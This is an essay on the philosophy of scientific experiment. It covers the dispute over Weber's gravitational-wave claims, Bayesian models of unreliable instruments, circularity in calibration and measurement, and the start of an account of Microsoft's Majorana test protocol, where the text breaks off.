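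Franklin's statement that Weber could not detect the pulses may be too strong. Franklin reproduces a graph from Weber's group in which the nonlinear method responds several times to one powerful artificial pulse. Weber also wrote in 1977 that his group occasionally added false signals to its data and could detect them. The evidence fits the weaker claim that the nonlinear method missed many short pulses that the linear method detected. Weber agreed that the linear method was better for short pulses.

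### Does a push resemble a wave?

Collins replies that calibration works only if the surrogate signal affects the instrument in the same way as the thing being sought. With a voltmeter this assumption is trivial because, as he puts it in a passage Boyd quotes, "a voltage is a voltage is a voltage!" With gravitational waves it was open to question, since nobody had a known wave to compare with the calibrating push. In notes on *Changing Order*, Collins writes that Weber could have defended his case for longer if he had refused to accept the calibration.

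Some physicists had used surrogates that were closer to gravitational waves. They moved heavy objects near a bar so that the changing pull of gravity made it vibrate. Collins thinks Weber could have rejected these tests too, because the pull of a nearby mass differs from a wave that has travelled across space.

Weber did not reject calibration, but he used its results in a way that fits Collins's account well. In *More on gravity waves* (Physics Today, 1975), he reported running both methods together for two and a half months and finding more events with the nonlinear one. His student Gustave Rydbeck suggested that the waves might have lasted longer than Garwin thought and changed frequency as they passed, which would move the point on the paper in a spiral and so change the bar's energy. On this view, the critics had shown only that their detectors could find short pulses, which the waves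 were not, and Weber treated the failed calibration as a discovery about the waves.

The critics tested this defence by running the nonlinear method on their own data, and they still found nothing. This is better evidence than the artificial pulses, because it needs no surrogate signal. Whatever gravitational waves are like, if Weber's method could find them in his bars, it should also have found them in similar bars elsewhere. Peter Kafka and a colleague applied a close approximation of Weber's method to data from the Munich and Frascati detectors, the closest copies of his. Franklin notes that Weber never explained these results. Ronald Drever, who ran the Glasgow detectors, also searched specifically for longer pulses and found none.

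Drever's group also tested Weber's 1970 suggestion that energy might be stored in the structure of the metal and that a weak wave could release it. This would explain how his bars could respond to waves that seemed too weak to detect. The group first gave its detector pulses just too small to notice, to see whether stored energy would make them detectable. In two months, none became detectable. The group then sent in a train of five equal, larger pulses. If the metal was releasing stored energy, the first pulse should have used some of it up and the later ones should have looked smaller, but there was no significant change.

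Collins could say that a wave might release the energy even if a push does not, and Drever's tests don't rule that out. But Weber's defenders would then have to assume that waves affect metal in a way that a push doesn't, and they had no other evidence for this. They would also have to explain why the same waves didn't release energy in the critics' bars.

Tyson also pointed out that Weber had made his detectors more than ten times as sensitive since 1970, yet the ratio of his supposedly real coincidences to chance ones had stayed roughly the same. If gravitational waves were causing the extra coincidences, better detectors should have raised that ratio. This objection uses Hacking's argument from intervention against a result, because Weber changed the instrument and the effect did not respond as it should have.

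Tyson admitted that he and Weber were looking for different patterns. He looked for jumps that lasted and filtered out momentary spikes, to which Weber's method was especially sensitive. Earlier motion kept affecting Tyson's bar for about 100 seconds, so a wave that set it ringing would not usually leave a spike that vanished at once, though faulty electronics could easily do so. Tyson could give this reply to a critic who might say that he had filtered out the waves.

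Collins is therefore right that no calibration could have forced Weber to give up his position. But calibration did make that position harder to defend, since each new test required him to adopt a further belief about gravitational waves.

### The errors in the Maryland data

Other criticisms didn't depend on what gravitational waves are like. Most of them appear in Garwin's December 1974 letter to Physics Today.

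David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found a mistake in a Maryland computer program. The program read the data in blocks of 1,000 intervals, each a tenth of a second long. If one detector recorded an event in the first or last interval of a block, the program matched it with the next event at the other detector, no matter how much later that event came, and recorded the two as simultaneous. Douglass wrote to Weber in September 1973, and Weber's group found and corrected the error within a week. But according to Garwin, the error had created nearly all the "real" coincidences on a four-day tape that Douglass had checked.

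Weber replied that two other laboratories had made bigger mistakes than his when they processed the same tape, and that it took 14 months for everyone to reach reasonable agreement. He said that after corrections the tape still showed eight events a day, as he had published. In 1975 he printed a graph of the corrected data with an excess of 5.7 standard deviations, and said that three independent scientists had checked the computing. The two men made incompatible claims about the same four days, and we can't tell from their letters who was right. If Weber's corrected figure was sound, the programming error cannot explain his results, but it still gave others good reason to want to check the rest of his programs.

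Garwin also objected to the timing of Weber's coincidences. In Weber's latest data, the extra coincidences all fell within a single interval of a tenth of a second. Garwin and his IBM colleague James Levine suspected that Weber's electronics responded too slowly to place events so precisely. Levine simulated the equipment from its published description and found that real pulses would have spread over several intervals. Garwin concluded that the coincidences "could not have resulted from gravity waves". This argument would apply to anything that shook both bars at once, so it depends little on the shape of the waves. It does depend on how accurately Levine had reconstructed Weber's system, and Weber objected that Garwin had never analysed his tapes or studied his programs.

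The most embarrassing mistake was a mix-up of time zones. In *Gravitational Radiation Detector Magnetic Tapes from Rochester and Maryland*, Lee and Weber (1974) compared seven days of data from a Maryland bar with data from Douglass's bar in Rochester. They counted 391 coincidences, where chance would have produced about 338. They warned that the Rochester group had not verified the figures. At a conference in June 1974, Douglass revealed that one set of data used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time. The Maryland group had treated them as the same, so the coincidences it counted were between events four hours apart. Weber agreed that this had happened.

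A four-hour delay is an excellent version of the control that Weber used to count chance coincidences, because no gravitational wave takes four hours to get from Maryland to Rochester. Weber's group had accidentally tested its procedure on data that could not contain a signal, and had reported an excess. This resembles Chadwick's visit to Pettersson's laboratory, when the assistants kept counting flashes after he had blocked the particles.

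The comparison has limits. Garwin put the excess at 2.6 standard deviations, and chance alone produces one that large about once in 200 comparisons. Weber said that he had reported the excess without claiming a detection, and that it was even larger once his group had made all the known corrections. The larger excess helped his case less than he may have hoped, because it meant that the same two detectors had produced an excess whether or not the clocks agreed.

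### Choosing the threshold

To count coincidences, a physicist must decide how big a jump has to be to count as an event. Chance coincidences swamp the real ones if the threshold is too low, and nothing is left to count if it is too high. But a physicist who tries several thresholds and keeps the best result can produce an apparent signal where there is none.

Levine showed how by using a computer to generate two streams of random numbers with no signal in them. He divided the streams into 40 segments and tried three thresholds in each stream for every segment. He then kept whichever of the nine combinations produced the most coincidences at zero delay. The total expected by chance was 1,811 coincidences, and he got 258 more, an excess of about six standard deviations.

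The trick works because the gains are small but all go in the same direction. Each segment had about 45 chance coincidences, and the choice of threshold added only six or seven, no more than an ordinary fluctuation. Normally the fluctuations in 40 segments would largely cancel out, but Levine had kept the ones that raised the count, so they added up.

Garwin called this an extreme example, and it does not prove that Weber did the same. Garwin reported Weber as saying that when his group found no excess, "we try harder", but Weber said Garwin had misreported him. Franklin and Collins quote one of Weber's critics, who described him trying many thresholds on the same data until a peak appeared, but this was not an eyewitness account. Collins suggests that Weber might have been influenced by his time on a submarine chaser in the Second World War, where a false alarm wasted a few depth charges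 but a missed submarine could be fatal.

Weber answered the charge in 1976 by analysing nine days of data from December 1973 at a range of thresholds. The excess of coincidences over chance was 2.1 standard deviations at the lowest threshold, where about 10,000 coincidences were expected by chance. It was 3.0 at a higher threshold, where 1,069 were expected, and also at one so high that only 62 were expected. At some thresholds in between, it was more than 4. He concluded that the signal did not depend on the choice of threshold.

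This was a legitimate but incomplete answer to the accusation. The figures all come from the same nine days, and a strong pulse will cross every threshold, so they count as a single result. We also cannot tell from them whether Weber chose those nine days, or the nonlinear method, because doing so gave a good result. Franklin suggests that the only way to check would have been to let another physicist reanalyse the data.

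In the same paper, Weber explained why his nonlinear method found more coincidences than the linear one. The bar keeps ringing after a large pulse, and the nonlinear method may count several threshold crossings where the linear method counts one. He thought this made a real signal easier to see. For long periods the nonlinear method gave a result of more than 4 standard deviations while the linear method gave almost nothing. Levine pointed out that a large burst of noise would also produce several crossings, so the signal would gain no advantage over the noise. Repeated counting can also overstate the statistical significance, because several coincidences from one chance overlap are not independent.

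Weber listed his precautions against bias in a letter to *Nature* in 1977. He had taken no direct part in processing the data since 1972, and his group had checked that people and computers reached the same results.

### Was the rejection reasonable?

Franklin admits that physicists followed no formal procedure in weighing all this. There was no rule, for example, that an experimenter may make three errors but not four. Franklin still calls the physicists' judgement reasonable, because the critics had exchanged data and programs, calibrated their detectors, tried Weber's method as well as their own, and looked for the longer pulses that might have supported his claim.

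In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin says that the gravitational-wave case is "not at all typical" of experiments in physics. Usually, he says, the surrogate signal is obviously a good one, and where there is doubt, physicists go to considerable trouble to remove it. Franklin means this as a criticism of Collins for choosing an unusual example, but it is also an important concession. Good surrogates are hardest to find for new phenomena, so Collins's argument still stands for the kind of case he cared about most.

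The evidence against Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves was stronger than the evidence that there were none to detect. His errors gave physicists reason to doubt the detection, but to conclude that there were no waves, they had to trust the critics' null results, which relied on assumptions about what a wave would do to a bar. Separating these two questions makes much of the argument between Franklin and Collins easier to follow.

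### Later attempts to resolve the argument

Benoît Godin and Yves Gingras argued in *The Experimenter's Regress* (2002) that Collins had rediscovered an ancient sceptical argument. People need an agreed standard to settle a dispute, but if they disagree about the standard, they must settle that first. This problem arises for every claim to knowledge, so it isn't a special weakness of experiments. Godin and Gingras think scientists get out of it as everyone else does, by offering arguments that others find more or less convincing. Their account fits the letters between Garwin and Weber well, but it leaves open which arguments ought to convince people, which is what Franklin and Collins disagree about.

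In *The Experimenters' Regress Reconsidered* (2016), Uljana Feest examines a claim from psychology that listening to Mozart briefly improves people's spatial reasoning. She agrees with Franklin that scientists have real strategies for checking results, but thinks he underestimates tacit knowledge. Collins, in her view, is right that experimental results are often uncertain but fails to explain why scientists have good reason to doubt them. She considers such doubt productive because it can push researchers to discover and test assumptions they had not put into words. Similarly, in Weber's case, researchers began studying the length of the pulses only after other groups failed to find them.

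Slobodan Perović also challenged Franklin, whose reply to Collins treats calibration as separate from the measurement that follows it. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, physicists continue to calibrate their detectors during the experiment. For example, collisions that produce top quarks also produce W bosons. Physicists can use the known mass of the W boson to correct the energies their detectors record, then use such collisions to measure the mass of the top quark. Perović concludes that calibration and measurement are too closely connected for Franklin's version of the reply to work. He does not think this brings back the regress, and the example suggests why. The mass of the W boson comes from many earlier experiments, so the physicists can't adjust it to get the top quark mass they want.

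Boyd thinks Perović underrates ordinary calibration, which physicists at the collider also use. In her view, every calibration rests on some earlier procedure, and scientists stop the regress by provisionally accepting certain assumptions, which later results can force them to revise. Her answer is more modest than Franklin's because she does not claim a secure starting point, but it is probably closer to what Weber's critics were doing.

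In *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves*, Almassi (2009) looks for common ground between the two sides. He argues that a scientist's credibility is both a social matter and a form of evidence. When Garwin listed Weber's mistakes, he damaged Weber's reputation, but he also gave physicists a good reason to trust Weber's other results less. Almassi thinks Weber and his critics could both be reasonable, partly because they had seen different evidence. Weber said he relied on pen-and-ink records and on counts made while the detectors were running. Garwin answered that nobody had published these, although Weber said he had sent Garwin some of the counts in February 1974.

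The philosopher Richard Feldman holds that equally qualified experts who still disagree after sharing all their evidence should suspend judgement. Almassi replies that experimental physicists can rarely share everything. In seminar slides on Almassi's paper, Olson (2022) asks whether Almassi means that credibility is always evidence or only sometimes. The answer matters because a laboratory's record of programming errors is evidence about its next result, while the experimenter's nationality, which also appeared on Collins's list, is not.

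### Where Franklin and Collins still disagree

Franklin and Collins, who at first insulted each other, later wrote a paper together. They now agree that social factors play some part in the acceptance of scientific results, and they no longer see their disagreement as one of deep principle. In a remark from that paper, quoted by Boyd, Collins accepts that strategies like Franklin's are necessary for establishing a new phenomenon, but says they are not sufficient "where dispute runs deep".

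Franklin and Collins still disagree about whether the evidence was enough in Weber's case, and about why Garwin attacked Weber so forcefully. Franklin thinks Garwin believed that Weber was wrong and that others were wasting time and money on him, while Collins thinks Garwin realised that evidence and argument alone would not end the dispute. Both could be true. The remarks that members of Garwin's group made to Collins support Collins's view of their motives, but a physicist could have checked the clocks without knowing about those motives.

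## How much can a result prove when the instrument is also in doubt?

In 1973 a physicist weighing Weber's results was unsure whether strong gravitational waves reach the earth and whether the bars could detect them. Bayesian probability can deal with both uncertainties at once. It represents confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and provides a rule for revising that number as evidence comes in. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann 2002) applies the rule to instruments that may or may not work.

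### The model

The simplest version needs three numbers:

- *h* is the probability that the claim is true, as judged before the test.
- *r* is the probability that the instrument is reliable.
- *a* is the chance that an unreliable instrument gives a positive result anyway.

A reliable instrument is always right in this model. An unreliable one gives a positive result with probability *a* whether the claim is true or false. A positive result can therefore arise in every case except one:

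| Claim | Instrument | Probability of this case and a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| True | Reliable | *hr* |
| True | Unreliable | *ha*(1 − *r*) |
| False | Reliable | 0 |
| False | Unreliable | (1 − *h*)*a*(1 − *r*) |

The last column adds up to *hr* + *a*(1 − *r*), the total probability of a positive result. To find how likely the claim is after a positive result, divide the two rows in which it is true by this total. Dividing the rows with a reliable instrument by the same total gives the new level of trust in the instrument:

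P(claim, given a positive result) = *h*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

P(reliable, given a positive result) = *hr* / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

Suppose 2,000 laboratories each test a different surprising claim, and only one claim in a hundred is true. Half the instruments are reliable, and the unreliable ones give a positive result half the time, so *h* = 0.01 and *r* = *a* = 0.5. Of the 20 true claims, ten are tested with reliable instruments, and all ten get a positive result. The other ten are tested with unreliable instruments, and five get a positive result by luck. Of the 1,980 false claims, 990 are tested with unreliable instruments, and 495 get a positive result. Of the 510 positive results, 15 are for true claims and ten come from reliable instruments. A laboratory with a positive result should therefore put the probability that its claim is true at about 0.03 and the probability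 that its instrument is reliable at about 0.02, down from 0.5.

Someone who already thought the claim likely would draw the opposite conclusion about the same instrument. At *h* = 0.9, a positive result raises their trust in the instrument from 0.5 to about 0.64, and their confidence in the claim to about 0.96.

A reliable instrument gives a positive result exactly when the claim is true, so its probability of giving one equals the claim's probability, *h*. An unreliable instrument gives a positive result with probability *a*. A positive result therefore raises trust in the instrument only if *h* > *a*. This is the experimenter's regress, since people who disagree about the claim will also disagree about whether a positive result is evidence for or against the instrument's reliability.

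Null results divide people in the opposite way. With the same *r* and *a*, a null result lowers the believer's trust in the instrument from 0.5 to about 0.17 and leaves their confidence in the claim at 0.75, while the sceptic's trust in the instrument rises to about 0.66. Weber and his critics reacted to the failed replications in much the same way.

But the model also shows that a result can still be evidence despite the regress. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A positive result multiplies these odds by (*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*a*(1 − *r*)). This multiplier does not contain *h*, so a believer and a sceptic who start with the same view of the instrument will agree on the weight of the result. If *r* = *a* = 0.5, for example, the result triples the odds for both.

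The agreement doesn't last, because revising *r* in the light of the first result leaves the believer and the sceptic with different values for it. If the same instrument then gives a positive result for a second, unrelated claim, the believer multiplies the odds on that claim by 4.6 and the sceptic by only 1.04.

### What calibration adds

Calibration can raise *r* without relying on anyone's opinion of the claim. Bovens and Hartmann's example is a method for dating ancient objects, which archaeologists could test on objects with dates carved into them. In the simple model, an unreliable instrument with *a* = 0.5 has an even chance of passing each test by luck. Four passes in a row would raise *r* from 0.5 to about 0.94.

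Suppose calibration has raised *r* to 0.95. A positive result now raises the probability of the sceptic's claim from 0.01 to about 0.28, compared with 0.03 before calibration, but the claim is still probably false. A single positive result would make it more likely than not only if *r* were above 0.98.

Collins replied that a bar might respond to a surrogate signal, such as a push, but not to a wave. Suppose there is an even chance that the calibration carries over to the new effect, and that otherwise *r* stays at 0.5. A positive result then raises the claim's probability to only about 0.06. This is well below the midpoint between 0.03 and 0.28 because the positive result is also evidence about the calibration. An instrument with *r* = 0.5 is far more likely to give a positive result for an implausible claim than one with *r* = 0.95, so the chance that the calibration carried over drops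 from 0.5 to about 0.12.

Lowering *a* can help even when nobody can calibrate the instrument. If *r* is still 0.5 but an unreliable instrument would give this particular result only one time in a hundred, the claim's probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.5. In a related argument about early instruments such as Galileo's telescope, Thebault and Okasha (2026) hold in *Confirmation and Artefact Asymmetry* that a poorly understood instrument can still provide evidence, depending on how likely a malfunction was to produce the observation. This helps explain why Weber's sidereal pattern impressed physicists, since there was no obvious reason for a faulty bar's readings to follow the stars.

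### When instruments share faults

A second instrument should also help if its faults are separate from the first's. If both then give a positive result, the odds triple twice, and the sceptic's probability for the claim rises to about 0.08. If the instruments share every fault, the probability stays at about 0.03, because any error in one also occurs in the other.

Bovens and Hartmann get a different figure for repeated use of one instrument, because they assume that an unreliable instrument gives random results. A random instrument would probably contradict itself sooner or later, so a second positive result is some evidence that the instrument works, and the claim reaches about 0.05. In some cases this effect is strong enough to make two results from one instrument better evidence than results from two independent ones. With *r* and *a* both at 0.2 and a claim that starts at 0.5, they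 calculate 0.80 for one instrument and 0.77 for two. (In this example they also let the predicted effect be merely likely if the claim is true.)

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) objects that unreliable sources in science are seldom random. An economist whose evidence is a misleading correlation will get the same number by recalculating it. Claveau therefore models an unreliable source as having a fixed bias, and the figure of 0.03 for fully shared faults comes from this model.

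Claveau's main example is OPERA, an experiment that in 2011 seemed to show particles called neutrinos travelling faster than light. He thinks physicists would have been indifferent to a repeat with an identical set-up, because they suspected a hidden bias that would have affected the repeat too. A second group, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but its own detector, so its measurement could expose a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam. The explanation turned out to be a fault in OPERA's detector.

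In most real cases, as in this one, only some faults are shared. Claveau found that making two sources more independent could occasionally weaken the evidence in such cases, but only when *r* was below about 0.18. Landes (2021) replies in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that these exceptions disappear with a better measure of partial independence. Neither result is much help to someone whose instruments share most of their faults.

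Even a small chance of a shared fault matters when many instruments agree. The table below shows the probability that the claim is true when every instrument gives a positive result, still with *h* = 0.01 and *r* = *a* = 0.5. In the last column, the instruments are independent except for a 1 per cent chance of a shared fault that would make them all give positive results.

| Positive results | Separate faults | All faults shared | 1 per cent chance of a common fault |
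|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

In the last column, ten positive results are weaker evidence than five. Half of these instruments are unreliable, so even if the claim is true, some of the ten should have given a negative result. Complete agreement suggests that something has affected them all. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and the number tests used in cryptography, and finds that even a low rate of shared failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. The same problem applies when an AI system shares faults with the tests of its work.

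### Where the model falls short

The figures depend heavily on *h*, which the model takes as given. Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, studied how physicists handle this problem when estimating the properties of colliding black holes. At first, the physicists mostly used starting probabilities, or priors, that assumed as little as possible, and checked how much the answers changed under different ones. Once they had a catalogue of collisions, they estimated how masses and spins are distributed across the population and used that distribution as the prior for each event. This changed some conclusions. The original analysis of the collision GW170729 had ruled out zero for the black holes' combined spin along their orbital axis, but the new prior made zero possible again.

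Linnemann and Wüthrich conclude that when a result depends strongly on an uncertain prior, physicists treat the result as a reason to investigate further, even if the claim has become much more probable. This is sensible, but a new kind of effect has no catalogue to draw on. Weber had no earlier detections from which to estimate *h*.

The model also simplifies by treating an instrument as either perfect or useless, so a single contradiction between two readings of the same thing proves that the instrument is unreliable. Real detectors make occasional errors. An article on the British Society for the Philosophy of Science website describes a more realistic model in which good sources make random errors and biased ones are sometimes right.

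Erik Olsson's model goes further and allows any degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compared it with a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model in computer simulations. Each simulated person received ten reports from one source and revised both their belief in the claim and their trust in the source after every report. With no prior information about the claim, these simulated people did hardly better than someone who never revised their trust. Those who began with moderate trust also failed to notice when a source was consistently wrong.

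Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can establish how reliable a source is without a record of predictions whose outcomes are known. This supports part of Collins's argument, because a new field has few such records.

The basic model also assumes that the instrument's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true. Bovens and Hartmann drop this assumption for cases where the theory behind the instrument is connected to the claim. They show that the connection can strengthen the evidence. In one of their examples, a positive result raises the probability of an implausible claim from 0.1 to 0.20 if the theory is connected to the claim, but only to 0.16 if the theory is equally trusted but unconnected. The connection makes the instrument more likely to work if the claim is true, so a positive result casts less doubt on the instrument. When the claim is already plausible,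 they find that a positive result supports it more if the theory is unconnected.

The model's most serious gap is that it leaves out explanations nobody has thought of. It treats every false positive as a failure of the instrument, but a working instrument can also respond to something else. Bovens and Hartmann accept that repeated agreement doesn't support a claim if the instrument accurately measures the wrong thing. Suppose *r* is 0.95 after calibration, and a rival effect with a prior of 0.02 would also set off a working instrument. A positive result then raises the probability of the original claim to about 0.18 instead of 0.28, and that of the rival to about 0.36. Physicists can include such a rival once someone has proposed it, but until then they don't know what probability to assign it. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, warns that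 statistical claims in these fields need to be read in context for this sort of reason.

### Objections to the Bayesian approach

Bayesians usually say that a result confirms a claim if it makes the claim more probable. Brössel and Huber (2015), in *Bayesian Confirmation*, argue that this notion cannot be used to judge how far a claim deserves belief, which is its main purpose. One can see why from the sceptic's first positive result, which confirms the claim by tripling its odds but leaves it 97 per cent likely to be false. Bradley replies that confirmation is useful both for judging claims and for measuring the value of experiments, and that a rough concept can be worth having alongside a precise one. The dispute matters little for the calculations here, because they give the final probability as well as the change.

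Mayo (1997) raises a deeper objection in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, rejecting the use of personal degrees of belief to decide whether a claim or an auxiliary assumption is at fault. Her alternative, error statistics, judges a test by how often it would mislead. Some of the best evidence against Weber, such as the excess his group found in data recorded four hours apart, showed that his method could mislead.

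But an error rate alone is not enough to judge how far to believe a surprising claim. The calibrated instrument with *r* = 0.95 gives a positive result for 97.5 per cent of true claims and only 2.5 per cent of false ones. That is a good test by most standards, but if only one claim in a hundred is true, more than two-thirds of its positive results will be wrong.

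## When is it a vicious circle to use a theory in its own test?

Scientists sometimes test a theory with an instrument that they built and calibrated using that same theory. This does not always spoil the test, even though it looks like arguing in a circle.

Ritson and Staley (2020), in *How uncertainty can save measurement from circularity and holism*, warn of evidential circularity, in which scientists assume a theoretical claim to produce a measurement and then use that measurement as evidence for the claim. Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, define the problem similarly but call it inferential circularity. They add that the assumption must play a "constitutive role" in the measurement, so using the theory under test somewhere in the experiment is not enough to make the test circular.

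For Ritson and Staley, a result depends on an assumption if the procedure would not produce the result without that assumption or a replacement for it. A different procedure might still produce the result without the assumption. They also exclude cases in which scientists assume only the surrounding theory. For example, the physicists who found the Higgs boson in 2012 relied heavily on the Standard Model, the particle theory that predicts it, but this is not circular in Ritson and Staley's sense as long as the physicists did not also assume that the Higgs boson exists.

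Doboszewski and Elder describe two ways in which relying on a theory can do harm, and these give a working test:

- Could the result have gone against the assumption? If the method makes a contrary result impossible, or very unlikely even when the assumption is false, the result is little or no evidence for it.
- Is there an independent check, a second route to the result that does not use the assumption? Without one, scientists may be unable to find or remove a bias that the assumption has introduced.

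### Oil drops, moving mirrors and mercury

To measure the electron's charge, Millikan watched tiny charged oil drops between two metal plates. He calculated each drop's weight from its speed as it fell through the air, and its charge from its speed when he switched on an electric field. He assumed from the start that charge comes in equal units, and he found charges that were whole-number multiples of a single value. But Doboszewski and Elder report that the philosopher James Woodward argues Millikan might well have found otherwise, because the charges could have fallen anywhere on the scale. Felix Ehrenhaft, who made similar measurements in Vienna, did report charges smaller than Millikan's unit, so the method allowed a contrary result.

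But the first question applies to everything Millikan did, including his choice of which drops to publish. If he had thrown out every drop that didn't fit, he could not have found a contrary result, even if the apparatus could have produced one. Rejecting the drop he marked "Won't work" made a contrary result slightly harder to find.

Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested the ether theory in 1887. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles and brought them back together to form a pattern of bands. If the earth was moving through the ether, turning the apparatus should have shifted the bands by about 0.4 of a band's width. They saw less than a twentieth of that. To calculate the expected shift, they needed to know how mirrors reflect light, and according to the ether theory, a mirror moving through the ether reflects light at a slightly different angle from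 one at rest. So their account of how the apparatus worked depended partly on the theory they were testing. On the philosopher Ronald Laymon's reading, this was harmless because allowing for the moving mirrors does not change the expected shift by an amount that anyone could have detected. Physicists can check this by calculation, without a second instrument.

Allan Franklin's example of a vicious circle is using a mercury thermometer to show that substances expand when they get hotter. The circle is tightest when the substance is mercury, because if "hotter" just means that the mercury has risen, the test cannot fail. An iron bar could fail the test by shrinking as the mercury rises. But if the bar expands, the experimenter has learned only that iron and mercury expand together, not yet that heat is the cause.

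Doboszewski and Elder's remedy is to calibrate the mercury thermometer against a different kind of thermometer. An alcohol thermometer would be a poor choice because it also works by expansion. A thermocouple, which produces a voltage when the ends of two joined metals are at different temperatures, would be much better. But someone must have calibrated the thermocouple too, and early scientists had no trusted thermometer of any kind.

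### How scientists built a temperature scale

To turn the height of a mercury column into a temperature, the scientists who developed thermometers had to know how the height varies with temperature. To find that out, they had to measure the temperature at each height, which takes a thermometer. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, explains how they dealt with this problem.

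People first judged temperature by touch. They then made thermoscopes, such as a tube of liquid that rises when things feel hotter, which rank temperatures without giving them numbers. People trusted the thermoscope at first because it agreed with their sense of touch, but later used it to correct that sense. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water, while the thermoscope gives a single reading.

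Next they needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. A thermoscope was good enough to look for these, because it only had to show whether its liquid returned to the same height. The temperature of boiling water was less steady than people had assumed. Jean-André De Luc, a scientist from Geneva, removed the dissolved air from some water and heated it to about 112 °C before it boiled. Steam was steadier, and in 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended using it.

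Makers then divided the space between the fixed points into equal degrees, which assumes that the liquid expands evenly. But thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air, though set to agree at the fixed points, disagreed between them. De Luc tried to find the best one by mixing equal amounts of hot and cold water, which he expected to end up halfway between the two temperatures. Mercury came closest. His critics replied that he had assumed water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, which nobody could check without a good thermometer.

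In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers using almost no theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same kind agree with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different sorts of glass disagreed, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. This showed that the mercury thermometers could not all be right, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly.

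Finally, William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without mentioning any particular substance. He and James Joule used ordinary thermometers to measure how real gases depart from the ideal gas of the theory, then used those measurements to correct gas thermometers. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which scientists adopt a standard they know is imperfect and use what they learn with it to improve the standard.

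This history passes the first part of the working test, because later results could contradict earlier assumptions, and several times they did. It is harder to say whether the scientists were approaching the truth or only making their instruments agree. Many philosophers have concluded from such feedback loops that measurements can only be made consistent with each other. Isaac, in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, argues instead that successful measurement gives limited but true knowledge of some stable "fixed points". Regnault's result supports a modest version of this, because the mercury thermometers disagreed regardless of what he wanted.

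Scientists who want to copy the method need a phenomenon they can reproduce. Anyone could boil water again and compare the new reading with the old one, but Weber and his critics could not produce a gravitational wave on demand.

### Must the instrument's theory be independent?

Peter Kosso, who wrote the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on observation, proposes that scientists can break the circle if the instrument's theory is independent of the theory under test. For example, a doctor can use a mercury thermometer to test a diagnosis because the physics of mercury doesn't depend on that diagnosis. To apply this, scientists would list the assumptions they need to get from the instrument's reading to the reported result, and check that the claim under test is not among them. Ian Hacking gave a similar answer.

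Testing a claim with an independent theory is a good idea when possible, but it does not guarantee a sound result. A thermometer with its marks in the wrong place will still mislead the doctor. Sometimes no independent theory is available, which is part of the difficulty in testing general relativity with the gravitational-wave detector LIGO.

The condition is also too strict, as Ritson and Staley show with a measurement from ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. ATLAS physicists measured the ratio of positive to negative W bosons produced when protons collide. This ratio depends on how the smaller particles inside a proton share its momentum, and several groups of physicists publish rival estimates of how they do. The ATLAS team needed one of these estimates for the simulations it used to correct for collisions its detector had missed. It then used the measured ratio, 1.295,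 to test the estimates. The ratio agreed better with the CT14 estimate than with its rival ABM12, and some of the simulations had relied on CT10, an earlier estimate from the group behind CT14.

This seems to violate Kosso's condition, but it did little harm. The ATLAS physicists replace an assumption with plausible alternatives, see how far the result moves, and widen the error bars accordingly. The choice of estimate added an uncertainty of about 0.1 per cent to the correction, out of a total of nearly 2 per cent, so using CT10 could hardly have pushed the ratio towards CT14. If the choice had mattered more, the wider error bars would have covered the rival predictions as well, and the physicists could not have used the result to favour any of them.

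Ritson and Staley conclude that a circular argument can still provide real support. They seem to be right about this case, but physicists can replace an assumption only with alternatives that someone has thought of. If all the published estimates shared a mistake, the error bars would not reflect it.

Astronomers have built up strong evidence for Newton's theory of gravity by assuming it. Doboszewski and Elder take this example from the philosopher George Smith. Astronomers calculated an orbit from the theory, found a small discrepancy with the observed orbit, and looked for another body whose pull would explain it. They discovered Neptune this way in 1846. The search could also fail. Astronomers looked for an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit but didn't find one, and the orbit later became evidence for Einstein's theory instead.

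### Microsoft's test for Majorana states

The working test can be hard to apply, as a current dispute in physics shows. Microsoft wants to build a quantum computer from Majorana states, which theorists expect at the two ends of certain very thin superconducting wires. The two ends would share a single quantum state, so a disturbance at one end could not change the information stored in that state. Majorana states should appear only when the wire is in what physicists call a topological phase. No one has a wire that all sides agree is in this phase, so Microsoft's physicists, like Weber's critics, have no known example to calibrate against.

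The usual sign of a Majorana state is a peak in conductance (how easily current flows) at zero voltage. Defects in a wire can produce ordinary states with the same peak, and physicists have already had to retract one claim based on such peaks. Pikulin, van Heck and colleagues (2021), in *Protocol to identify a topological superconducting phase in a three-terminal device*, therefore proposed a stricter test, the topological gap protocol. It has two stages:

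1. Physicists vary the magnetic field and the voltage on a nearby electrode, and look for settings that give a peak at both ends of the wire.
2. Around those settings, they apply a voltage at one end and measure the current at the other. Electrons can travel the whole length of the wire only above a certain energy, called the gap. In theory the gap must close and reopen as the wire enters the topological phase.

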